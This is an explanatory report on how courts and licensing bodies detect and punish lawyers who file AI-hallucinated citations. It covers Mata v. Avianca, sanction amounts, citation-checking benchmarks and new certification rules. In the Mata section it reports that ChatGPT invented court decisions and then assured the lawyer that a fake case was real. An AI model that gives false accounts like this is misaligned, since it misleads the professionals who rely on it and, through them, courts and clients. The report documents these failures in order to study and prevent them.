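# Professional Discipline as a Way of Detecting AI Failures

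## What professional discipline is and what counts as an AI error

Professional discipline is the process by which courts and licensing bodies investigate and punish people who practise a regulated profession, such as law or medicine. A professional licence is official permission to do work that is illegal without it, such as arguing another person's case in court or prescribing a drug. It comes with duties, and the body that grants it can usually restrict it or take it away. Since 2023, courts and licensing bodies have faced a new kind of case, in which a licence holder passed on false information from an AI system. Often this is a hallucination, which is AI output that states something false as fact, such as a court decision that does not exist. Courts and regulators publish many of their decisions, so there is now a public record of AI failures in real work.

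### Who can punish whom

Four kinds of bodies handle professional discipline in the United States. They can discipline the person who used an AI system but not the company that built it.

Courts have authority over the papers filed with them and the lawyers they allow to appear. This includes papers from self-represented litigants, who have no lawyer and no licence to lose. A sanctions case starts when the opposing side asks for a sanction, or penalty, or when the judge issues a show-cause order, which directs someone to explain in writing why they should not be penalized. Many penalties are mild, such as a reprimand or a training course. In the most severe cases, a judge can bar a lawyer from that court or end the lawsuit as a punishment. A federal judge in New York imposed such "case-terminating sanctions" over false AI-generated citations and then ordered the lawyer who filed them to pay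 nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A trial judge cannot cancel a lawyer's state licence but can make a referral, which is a report to the body that issued it.

That body is the bar regulator, which governs every lawyer licensed in its state, whether or not the lawyer goes to court. Most bar regulators work under the state's highest court, and most of their cases start with complaints from clients, opposing lawyers and judges. The American Bar Association (ABA), the profession's national organisation, says in its model sanctioning standards that discipline is meant to protect the public and the administration of justice. The proceedings are neither civil nor criminal, and under the ABA's *Rule 18* (2020) the regulator must prove misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a heavier burden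 than in an ordinary civil suit. The most severe sanction is disbarment, which ends a person's status as a lawyer. Washington Courts' *ELC 13.1 Sanctions and Remedies* (2002), one state's official list, places suspension and reprimand below disbarment and lists admonition separately as a lesser measure.

The Office of Enrollment and Discipline (OED) licenses and disciplines the people who practise before the US Patent and Trademark Office. These include patent agents, who have passed the agency's exam but need not be lawyers. OED can open an investigation based on a complaint or information from any source, including the agency's own staff. The most severe penalty is exclusion from practice before the agency.

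State medical boards license physicians and can discipline them, up to revoking their licences. Many cases start with a patient's complaint, and boards also receive reports from hospitals, malpractice insurers and other boards.

### The signing duty

In American courts, whoever signs or submits a paper vouches for having made a reasonable check of it. This signing duty long predates chatbots, but it makes lawyers answerable for AI output in the papers they submit. In federal civil lawsuits, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under the text in the U.S. Code (2022), at least one lawyer must sign every paper that a represented party files, and people without lawyers must sign their own. By presenting a paper, the signer mainly certifies that the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a non-frivolous case for changing it, and that the factual claims have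 evidence behind them or probably will have. The certification covers only the signer's belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so the signer need not be right.

The rule's drafters have tightened that standard over time. In 1983 they replaced a test of good faith with one of reasonableness. In 1993 they explained that they wanted to rule out any "empty-head pure-heart" excuse for plainly frivolous arguments. A judge should still ask what the signer could reasonably have believed at the time, given how long they had and whom they had to rely on.

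A lawyer cannot meet the duty by trusting someone else's check. The Supreme Court established this in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group*, a case about a lawyer who had signed papers making a baseless claim of forgery. Justice Scalia (1989) wrote for the majority that a signing attorney "cannot leave it to some trusted subordinate" to make sure a paper is sound, because the signature represents that the lawyer has personally applied judgement to it. The Court also held that only the individual signer, and not the law firm, could be punished. The drafters later reversed that part, and a firm now normally shares responsibility, but the signer's personal duty remains. In 1991 Justice O'Connor wrote the decision that extended the standard of reasonable inquiry to clients who sign papers themselves.

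If a lawyer cannot delegate the check to a partner with twenty years' experience, they cannot delegate it to software either. Compliance with the rule depends on what the signer did before signing, so the source of the draft matters only as one of the circumstances. Yet Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, observes that lawyers often sign court papers without considering what signing means.

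### Mata v. Avianca

In the first widely known case to apply this duty to a chatbot's output, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the suit, arguing that Mata had filed it too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governed his claim. Mata's lawyers argued that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

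In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) reconstructed what happened next. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always practised in state courts. His firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". He first told it to argue his side's position, and it replied with a general discussion of the law that cited no cases. He then typed requests such as "show me more cases", and ChatGPT described decisions that no court had issued. His colleague Peter LoDuca, the only lawyer of record, signed the resulting paper under penalty of perjury and filed it on March 1. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked up any of the authorities.

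On March 15, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and they listed seven. Castel also searched and could not find several of them, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce nine decisions. LoDuca filed purported copies or excerpts of all but one. In the fake *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a claim over one man's death became, without explanation, another man's claim over losing his seat on an overbooked flight. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided the case confirmed that the ruling was not authentic. On May 25, three weeks after a show-cause order, Schwartz first admitted where the cases had come from.

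Six of the decisions did not exist, and a seventh did not exist as cited. Later counts differ. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, gives nine, the number of decisions Castel had ordered LoDuca to produce. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings, lists ten fabricated items of case law.

Sloppy research alone would not have led to a penalty. Because Castel had raised the matter on his own initiative, the rule in his part of the federal system required him to find subjective bad faith, which means roughly that the lawyers knew they were misleading the court or deliberately avoided finding out. He found that both men had acted in bad faith. LoDuca had signed without making any inquiry, and had falsely claimed to be going on vacation to get more time. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet. He later claimed that ChatGPT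 had only supplemented his research, when it was the only source for his arguments.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, and that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted in March or April what they had done.

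Similar cases preceded *Mata*. Charlotin lists an April 2023 case in which a Brazilian electoral court fined a lawyer over a submission containing a fable co-written with ChatGPT, and an Australian appeal that May in which a self-represented litigant cited fictitious authorities, possibly with AI help. The problem also continued after *Mata* became notorious. The software developer Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalled hoping that the story would "inoculate" professionals against the same mistake, and called that hope naive. By October 2026 the database had grown to 2,184 cases, according to the legal-software company Vaquill (2026).

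### Error, harm and misconduct

In this report, an AI error is a mistake in professional work that AI output caused or helped to cause, whether or not anyone noticed it. Harm is the damage that follows. In *Mata*, the opposing side spent time and money exposing the fake citations, and the court lost time it could have spent on other cases. Misconduct is a legal conclusion that a licence holder broke a professional duty.

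A footnote in Castel's order describes an AI error that did almost no harm and involved no misconduct. Schwartz and the firm hired lawyers to answer the show-cause order, and the first version of those lawyers' brief listed three of the fake cases in its table of authorities. The lawyers caught the mistake and promptly corrected it, and Castel called it innocent. It was still an AI error, because cases invented by ChatGPT had ended up in another filing, even though the lawyers who wrote it knew the cases were fake. The public knows about the error only because Castel mentioned it in the footnote.

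The fake *Varghese* opinion then spread further, again without anyone breaking a duty. Castel attached a copy, watermarked as not to be cited, to his order as a warning. A librarian recounts in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal research services, at first included the full text, with links to other fake cases. Within days both had replaced the text with an image of it.

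Misconduct can also have little to do with the AI. LoDuca's lie about a vacation, which involved no chatbot, counted towards the finding of bad faith. In other cases, judges have found fake citations and punished nobody. Rodriguez cites *United States v. Cohen* (2024) as a case in which the court declined to sanction a lawyer who had unwittingly used fictitious case law.

The size of a penalty is therefore a poor measure of how badly an AI system failed. The American Bar Association's standards grade false statements to a court mainly by the lawyer's state of mind and the injury caused, so the same fake citation from the same software could lead to anything from a private admonition to disbarment. The standards recommend a private admonition for an isolated lapse that does little or no harm, a public reprimand for negligence that causes injury, and suspension for knowingly letting a false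 statement stand. Disbarment is for lawyers who meant to deceive and caused serious injury or the risk of it.

### From error to public record

An AI error that travels all the way through the system passes seven stages:

1. **Made.** A licence holder puts false AI output into professional work or acts on it.
2. **Noticed.** Someone sees that it is wrong. This may be an opponent, a judge, a client or the person who made the mistake.
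3. **Raised.** That person tells somebody who has the power to act.
4. **Decided in writing.** A court or agency sets out what happened and what follows from it.
5. **Referred.** A judge or official reports the professional to the licensing body.
6. **Disciplined.** The licensing body investigates and imposes a penalty.
7. **Published.** The outcome becomes public.

Real cases can skip stages. A client can complain directly to a bar regulator without going to court. *Mata* went straight from the fourth stage to the last, because Castel's order included no referral but was itself a public document. Outsiders depend on such orders, opinions and settlements as the record of a case. When a case does reach a bar regulator, the American Bar Association's *Model Rules for Lawyer Disciplinary Enforcement* call for notices of suspension and disbarment in the state bar's journal and a local newspaper.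 The rules also call for officials to notify every other jurisdiction that has admitted the lawyer. This can lead to reciprocal discipline, a penalty that one body imposes because another has already acted.

An error can go uncaught or unreported at any stage. A librarian at UNC Law Library who read many of these cases found it chilling that they show only "the instances when someone got caught" and a court reported it.

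The errors that do get through are recorded in order to judge people, and how much can be learned about AI from those records is an open question. Under Rule 11, a judge who imposes a sanction must describe the conduct being punished and explain the basis for the penalty, but does not have to describe the software. *Mata* contains an unusual amount of detail about ChatGPT, including the wording of the prompts, because Schwartz filed his chat history while defending himself. It shows that ChatGPT invented cases when asked for supporting ones, and that when Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was real, ChatGPT replied that it was. Castel's findings do not include the version of the model, how often the same prompts would have produced real cases, or how many other lawyers got similar answers that spring and checked them.

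## How courts find AI errors in filings

A fake citation is usually discovered when someone looks it up and can't find the case. American lawyers cite a decision by its volume and page in a published series of rulings, or by a number from a commercial database, so an invented reference matches either no case or an unrelated one. In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers searched for the cited cases, and Judge Castel repeated the search. In other cases, the court followed up months later, or the opposing side never searched.

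### From failed search to show-cause order

The opposing lawyer is the first person with a reason to read the cases cited in a brief, because they have to answer it. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that opposing lawyers often point out the fake cases, though judges sometimes discover them. Law clerks help judges review filings and do much of this checking.

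A search can miss a real case, because databases have gaps and lawyers mistype page numbers. The checker can search again by the parties' names, try a second database or, as in *Mata*, ask the court that supposedly issued the decision. If nothing turns up, the opponent can tell the judge in its next brief or in a letter. The judge may then order the filer to produce copies of the decisions, which should be easy for anyone who has read them.

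Courts can take a long time to find AI errors in filings. In *Rochon Eidsvig Rochon Hafer v. JGB Collateral* (Texas Court of Appeals, 2025), a brief filed in May 2024 cited four cases that neither the opponent nor the court could find. The opponent pointed this out in its own brief, but the lawyer who had cited the cases neither explained nor corrected the citations. The court ordered copies of the cases in April 2025, almost eleven months after the brief was filed.

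In a show-cause order, the judge can ask which tool the filer used, who drafted the passage and what anyone did to check it. The judge has to ask because a fake citation doesn't show which software produced it. Colorado Politics (2026) quoted the reply of a lawyer, Amarsingh, who had cited seven nonexistent cases. She wrote that she had made an argument and asked ChatGPT for a decision from a particular appeals court to support it. ChatGPT returned a plausible case name with made-up reasoning. Unless the filer also hands over the chat history, as Schwartz did in *Mata*, the judge largely has to trust such an account.

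Some inquiries are much more extensive. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (E.D. Okla. 2025), the judge held two show-cause hearings and considered affidavits and testimony about eleven filings before issuing a 23-page order.

Judges can also find AI errors through their own research. The Tenth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Denver, decided an appeal by a plaintiff named Moore, whose discrimination claims a lower court had dismissed. When the Tenth Circuit looked on Westlaw for the cases cited in her brief, it could not find eleven of them, and two others did not reasonably support her points. It upheld the lower court's decision and, as an alternative ground, dismissed her appeal as a sanction for misusing generative AI.

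### Who pays for the checking

The opposing client pays first for finding AI errors, because its lawyers search for them, though some clients get the money back. Bloomberg Government attributed the largest payments to opposing lawyers who had learned to ask for the cost of contesting an AI-tainted motion. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that a Chicago judge ordered a law firm to pay the other side's lawyers $49,500, and one of the firm's attorneys to pay them $10,000, over a brief with fourteen misrepresented legal propositions.

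Opponents who miss fabricated citations may not recover their legal fees. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which a California appeals court sanctioned a lawyer for fabricated citations but refused to award fees to the other side, which had apparently learned of the fakes only from the court's show-cause order. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's nonexistent cases, though it did not sanction him. Thomas Wilkinson, who sits on the American Bar Association's ethics committee, sees a "slippery slope" in sanctioning lawyers whose own papers are accurate. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, advises lawyers to stop assuming that an opponent's authorities exist. Following that advice makes detection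 more likely, but clients also pay for checks on briefs that contain no fabricated citations.

Fee awards to opponents do not make up for the time judges lose. Judge Lee Dunst of New York, who found five nonexistent cases in one motion, complained that he had to survey the law on AI misconduct instead of "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure." UIC Law Library counted 367 such federal cases in 2025 and more than 225 in the first three months of 2026.

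The search can also be expensive. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton study of automated citation checking, reports that commercial services routinely bill up to $100 per query. Self-represented litigants often cannot afford that. In Canada, where the nonprofit CanLII publishes judgments from all the country's courts for free, one tribunal reasoned that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search."

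### What an automated checker catches

Free software can already do the simplest check, which is whether a cited case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. Someone still has to read the case to see whether it supports the argument. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database involve a real authority cited for something it does not support.

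Liu and colleagues tested whether AI systems could do the fuller check by sorting citation errors into five types and measuring how many of each type a system caught. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5 with Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4.8, both with search tools.

| Type of error | Example | GPT-5 caught | Opus 4.8 caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | A filer cites *Graham v. Nyquist*, which matches no real case | 100% | 93.5% |
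| Case name mismatch | The database number given for *Tinch* belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page reference | A brief cites page 511 instead of page 514 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | "Falls within those carveouts" becomes "resides within those exclusions" | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | A lawyer cites a real defamation case for a point it does not address | 83.2% | 66.4% |

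To build the test, the researchers took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements by language models about what particular cases had decided, and checked those by hand. The resulting 1,300 excerpts contain 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them faulty. The final test used 390 of the excerpts. For each one, GPT-5 had up to 30 steps to search CourtListener and the web, read opinions and keep notes on what it had confirmed.

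With these tools GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% without them. That share is its recall. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was much lower. The headline F1 score of 55.0% combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Solving for precision gives 0.550 × 0.844 ÷ (2 × 0.844 − 0.550), or about 41%, which agrees with the 40.8% in the paper's results and means that roughly six in ten flags were false alarms. Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code agent, was correct in 76.1% of its flags but caught only 62.8% of the errors.

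Page references were hard partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions that the systems retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. The 52.8% figure is uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, an earlier summary by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, gave 18.2% for page references and 82.8% for overall recall.

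Cases that a CourtListener lookup could not find also caused false alarms. Of the 132 correct citations to such cases in the test, GPT-5 flagged a quarter as errors, Opus 4.8 flagged 11%, and Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%. Some apparent false alarms were real errors. GPT-5 found more than ten typing errors that human lawyers had left in the original briefs, and the researchers corrected their answer key.

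### False alarms when most citations are sound

These scores measure how well a system picked out faulty passages, rather than whole citations or filings. A flag counted as correct if it contained the marked passage or fell inside it. The scores therefore do not directly measure how often a system would wrongly flag an honest filer's work.

About a quarter of the citations in the dataset are faulty, far more than a court would expect in ordinary briefs. By a rough calculation, GPT-5 would catch about 208 of the 246 errors in 1,000 citations with that mix and raise about 300 false alarms, or 0.4 for each sound citation. If only 10 of the 1,000 were faulty, it would catch about 8 and raise almost 400 false alarms, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct. Opus 4.8 would catch about 6 of the 10 and raise about 64 false alarms.

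At those rates, an accurate brief with 50 citations would draw about 20 flags from GPT-5 and 3 from Opus 4.8. The real numbers may be lower, because some false alarms were probably for the wrong part of a citation that did contain an error. Even so, a clerk could check three flags far more easily than twenty, so precision matters at least as much as recall for a court that wants to screen every filing.

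Other tools have had narrower tests. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes an open-source checker that takes about eight minutes per document. Its developers tested it only on court filings that contained falsified citations, 26 in total.

### Whether newer models make fewer errors

Courts would need to do less checking if AI systems stopped inventing cases. Liu and colleagues tested eight models that were each the default in free ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They gave each model 92 drafting prompts, reconstructed from real filings that contained hallucinations, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o models from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

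These are minimum figures, because the researchers counted only nonexistent cases and mismatched names. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including less famous ones that take longer to verify. But the experiment covers free models that are now at least a year old, and its results may not hold for the stronger systems available in late 2026.

Demir tested several newer models on a related task. Each model read a passage from a court opinion and chose which of several holdings, or legal conclusions, the passage was citing. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir had removed the correct holding, so the right answer was "none". The six generative models still picked a holding in many of those questions, from 38% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for the much older GPT-4o-mini. Demir used low reasoning settings and mostly small, cheap models, and a multiple-choice test does not measure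 how often a model invents cases in a brief. Still, the results suggest that models can fail to recognize when the right authority is missing.

The strongest models still make mistakes that are harder to spot. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which these models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The cited cases were real, so a simple lookup would not have caught these errors.

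Reports differ on whether AI errors in court filings are declining. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that Charlotin has seen cases decline in 2026, which Charlotin credits to greater awareness and better models. Yet in Demir's count from Charlotin's database, 1,264 of 2,203 matters are from 2026, more than from all earlier years combined. Both could be right if cases peaked early in the year and then fell.

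### Verification and certification rules

Courts have also tried to make filers do more of the checking. Some rules require filers to disclose whether they used AI, so opponents and clerks know which filings to check more closely. Others require the signer to vouch for the citations, whatever tools they used.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a disclosure rule. The text printed by The Texas Lawbook would have required filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI in drafting or that a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy. The court dropped the proposal in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on Reuters. Lower courts made their own rules. A federal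 judge's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* in the District of Colorado requires every filing to include a statement of whether AI was used, signed by everyone who helped draft the filing.

In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida required signers of court filings to represent that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited" (*In re Amendments*, 2026). The rule covers lawyers and self-represented litigants and does not mention AI. A companion order bars lower courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements, which had created a "patchwork" across the state. Signers vouch for the soundness of a document only to the best of their knowledge and belief, but the citation clause has no such qualification. As written, an honest mistake about whether a case exists would still make the representation false, although judges can choose whether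 to impose a sanction.

Texas has proposed a similar rule, under which anyone who signs a filing would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. According to a comment published by Texas Courts, the rule is not meant for disputes about how to interpret real authorities. It would therefore not cover some of the subtler misrepresentations in the Princeton study, where it can be hard to tell a false account from an aggressive reading.

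The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* would require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate before submitting them to a court. The proposal would not bind self-represented litigants, because it changes the ethics rules for lawyers. It also responds to a request from the court to consider AI agents, which can carry out tasks without a human prompting each step. Managers would have to set policies for AI use, according to ABA Journal's *California bar proposes first AI-specific changes to ethics rules*.

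The Tenth Circuit is adopting a certification rule for AI use, a step the Fifth Circuit did not take. Henderson reports that from the start of 2027 the Tenth Circuit will require lawyers and self-represented litigants who use AI to certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations. The court's clerk told Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings, but the court kept seeing AI-assisted papers that nobody had checked properly.

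Black (2026), in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*, considers such rules redundant because reading and checking a document before signing it is basic legal competence. This objection is strong for licensed lawyers, but a new rule may do more for self-represented litigants, who may not know that chatbots invent cases. For both groups, a certificate helps only if it prompts the signer to check, since someone who trusts a fake citation can sign in good faith.

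Walter (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could*, proposes that filers submit copies of the cases they cite and that courts check them automatically on arrival. Software would have to compare the copies with a reliable source, because the copies themselves can be AI-generated, as the ones LoDuca filed in *Mata* were. Liu and colleagues also recommend automated screening at or before filing, but they give no example of a court that already screens citations this way. The closest precedent they cite is a project by Stanford and Los Angeles County that checks for defects in default judgments, which courts enter when one side fails to respond.

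### Errors in judges' own rulings

AI errors can also appear in courts' own rulings. Bloomberg Government reported that Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, had criticized two federal judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, for publishing faulty decisions. Lawyers in the two cases pointed out errors in July 2025, and both judges withdrew their rulings. In letters to Grassley that October, Neals attributed the errors to an intern's use of ChatGPT, and Wingate to a law clerk's use of the AI search service Perplexity.

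In a California dispute over visits to a pet dog, a lawyer and the trial court both missed two fake cases cited by the opposing lawyer. ABA Journal reports that Leslie Ann Munoz's lawyer cited the cases in a letter to the lawyer for her former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos. Torres's lawyer later cited them in a proposed order, which the trial court adopted. Torres appealed, and the appeals court agreed that the trial court had been wrong to rely on fake cases. But it held that he had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had drafted the order without verifying the citations.

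Federal judges answer to other judges for misconduct. Under the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980, anyone can file a complaint, which normally goes to the chief judge of the regional appeals court. The chief judge can dismiss it or appoint a committee to investigate, and a council of judges can then reprimand the accused judge or temporarily stop assigning them new cases. Only Congress can remove a federal judge, through impeachment. States have their own judicial conduct commissions.

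The federal complaint process excludes challenges to the merits of a ruling, so a party who only wants a mistake fixed must either appeal or ask the judge to correct it. A lawyer who finds an AI error in a ruling may therefore have to raise it with the same judge who will decide the rest of the client's case.

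## How courts punish AI errors and pass cases to regulators

A judge who confirms that a citation is fake can use several legal powers to punish the lawyer who filed it. In April 2025, Judge Dunst of New York put the usual penalty for AI errors at $1,500 to $5,000, according to Bloomberg Government. Some judges have since imposed much harsher penalties, often citing the lawyer's behaviour after the error was found.

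### Where the power to punish comes from

In *Miller v. Regions Bank* (2026), Judge Harold Mooty of the Northern District of Alabama used four legal powers against Gregory Harp, a lawyer who practises alone, and explained what each could do. In November 2025, Harp had filed a brief with four quotations that Mooty could not find in the cited cases or anywhere else. Harp denied that AI had written any of the brief. On April 20, 2026, Mooty ordered him to hand over his ChatGPT history. Three days later, Harp deleted the account and requested a $5.27 refund for the unused week, which cut off his access at once. He then gave the court an unsigned note saying that the account "has been deleted" and that he had tried in good faith to recover it.

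Mooty applied Rule 11 to the false quotations, so he did not have to find that Harp knew they were false. When a judge raises a Rule 11 violation without a motion from the other side, the federal appeals court that covers Alabama requires conduct "akin to contempt". Mooty reads that as less than bad faith, whereas in *Mata* Judge Castel had to find bad faith. The same careless brief could therefore bring a penalty in Alabama and none in New York. Rule 11 also limits a penalty to what is enough to deter a repeat.

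Mooty used other powers to deal with the missing chats. Because Harp had destroyed evidence, Mooty could presume that the chats would have shown ChatGPT inventing the quotations, but that presumption is not a punishment. He also held Harp in civil contempt for disobeying the order. Judges use civil contempt to make someone obey an order or compensate the people harmed by the disobedience. Harp could no longer comply, and no party had lost money, so the finding carried no penalty of its own.

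For the destruction itself, Mooty relied on the court's inherent authority, which judges hold without any statute or written rule. In *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), the Supreme Court confirmed that this authority covers the full range of abuses in a lawsuit and includes the power to dismiss the case. The Court also told judges to use the authority with restraint, and mainly where the written rules are not "up to the task". Mooty made the required finding of bad faith.

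A court's inherent authority includes control over its own bar, the lawyers it allows to appear. Mooty suspended Harp from practising in the Northern District of Alabama for six months, removed him from the case and sent the order to the Alabama State Bar. The suspension does not affect Harp's state licence.

Federal appeals courts have a written version of the same power. Rule 46 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure lets them suspend or disbar members of their own bar for "conduct unbecoming", and they can also apply the ethics rules of the state where the lawyer's main office is.

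### From a training course to $110,000

Some judges have ordered lawyers to learn about AI. Bloomberg Law's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* describes a lawyer who used a chatbot to prepare part of a client's sworn declaration. A judge ordered him to take two hours of classes about AI and pay for the other side's reply. In Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025), a lawyer had to take a course on AI hallucinations and pay more than $20,000, although the judge was only "highly" suspicious that she had used AI.

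Judges can also strike a filing, which means the court ignores it. This can hurt the client more than the lawyer. In June 2026, Oregon's highest court went further and dismissed a petition, OPB reported in *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026).

Oregon also has something close to a price list. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio*, the Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) struck a brief and charged the lawyer $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. The bill came to $2,000. Nine days later a federal magistrate judge, Mark Clarke, borrowed the prices for *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in which a woman was suing her brothers over the family winery. Her lawyers' briefs contained 15 nonexistent cases and 8 fabricated quotations:

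15 × $500 + 8 × $1,000 = $15,500

Clarke doubted that a fixed penalty would deter anyone, because a lawyer could decide that outsourcing research to a chatbot was worth the risk. He therefore added the other side's legal fees of $94,704.38, bringing the total to $110,204.38, according to Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026). The fees make up 86% of that total, so it mostly reflects how much work the opposing lawyers had to do.

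Stephen Brigandi, the California lawyer who led the case, owes most of the money. Timothy Murphy, who sponsored Brigandi's appearance in Oregon and practices there, owes about $14,000. Murphy did not write or sign the briefs, but Clarke punished him because he "failed to meaningfully participate in the case", as Keckley (2026) reports in *Out-Of-State Counsel's Fake Citations Cost Oregon Atty $14K*.

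The client, Joanne Couvrette, lost more than either lawyer stood to pay. Clarke permanently dismissed her $12 million suit, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. He relied partly on unrebutted evidence that Couvrette herself had probably used AI to draft the briefs. Rule 11 protects represented clients from fines over their lawyers' legal arguments, but a court can still dismiss their claims.

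The amount a court orders may also differ from the amount paid. By June 2026 Brigandi had not paid the $15,500, and Clarke ordered him to explain why his failure to pay was not contempt. The next month Brigandi told the court that he had never used AI.

Oregon judges have already departed from their schedule of fines. In *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission* (2026), they calculated a fine of at least $16,500 but imposed $10,000. Vaquill reports that they gave the lawyer credit for a detailed explanation, for new office procedures, and for having responded before *Ringo* set the schedule.

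### Whether concealment costs more than the error

Mooty's rulings provide the best evidence that judges punish concealment more harshly than the error itself. Two months before he suspended Harp, he ruled on a brief by Edward May that contained two invented quotations. According to the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order Against Edward Eugene May, II* (2026), May admitted that he had drafted the brief with ChatGPT and another AI tool, OpenCase, and had failed to check the quotations. He also filed his explanation 26 minutes late and arrived about ten minutes late for the hearing. Mooty reprimanded him publicly and made him send the order to his opponents and judges in other cases, but expressly decided against a fine, a suspension or a referral.

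Harp received essentially the same reprimand for his four quotations. The suspension, the removal from the case and the referral were for what he did afterwards, and Mooty wrote that he had separated the penalties to make that distinction clear. However, besides hiding an error, Harp destroyed evidence that a judge had ordered him to produce, which could lead to suspension even in a case that didn't involve AI.

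*Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* better isolates the effect of evasion. Heather Hersh, a Texas lawyer, was appealing a penalty against a colleague for filing a baseless suit. The appeal succeeded, but her reply brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. When the Fifth Circuit asked for an explanation, she blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. The judges checked the case summaries on three free websites and found none of the false material. Two other sources she named were AI products. Elrod (2026) wrote for the court that Hersh would probably have received a lesser penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

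Even so, the penalty was only $2,500. The Fifth Circuit neither suspended Hersh nor ordered a referral, although a judge in another case had sanctioned her the previous year after finding that she had acted recklessly.

Two cases from Oregon's federal court fit the claim better. The Washington State Bar Association's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) contrasts *Couvrette* with *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, in which a firm promptly admitted to two fake citations and took remedial steps that satisfied the court. In *Couvrette*, Brigandi deleted the fake cases from his briefs but left in most of the legal claims they had supported, with no authority cited for them. Clarke called this an attempted cover-up. But Brigandi had also filed many more fake citations, over several months, so his lack of candour does not explain the whole difference in outcome.

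Comparisons between courts weaken the claim further. Kusmin Amarsingh, the lawyer who had asked ChatGPT for a case to support her argument, admitted using AI, but the Tenth Circuit still fined her $1,000 and referred her to Maryland's disciplinary authorities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). The court that fined Hersh did not refer her, even though she was evasive.

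Judges disagree even within Mooty's own court. Although lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* confirmed that ChatGPT had invented their citations, another judge of the Northern District of Alabama (2025) held that reprimands and modest fines were "insufficient deterrents". She removed the lawyers responsible from the case and referred them to the state bar. Mooty quoted her ruling when he reprimanded May, but did not remove him from his case or refer him to the state bar.

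Candour can therefore greatly reduce a lawyer's penalty before a particular judge, but which judge hears the case may matter as much. The published cases also cannot show whether concealment helps lawyers on average, because judges punish only the attempts that fail. A judge who believes that a fake citation was a typing error may not issue a sanctions order.

### Lnu v. Blanche and Matter of Sethi

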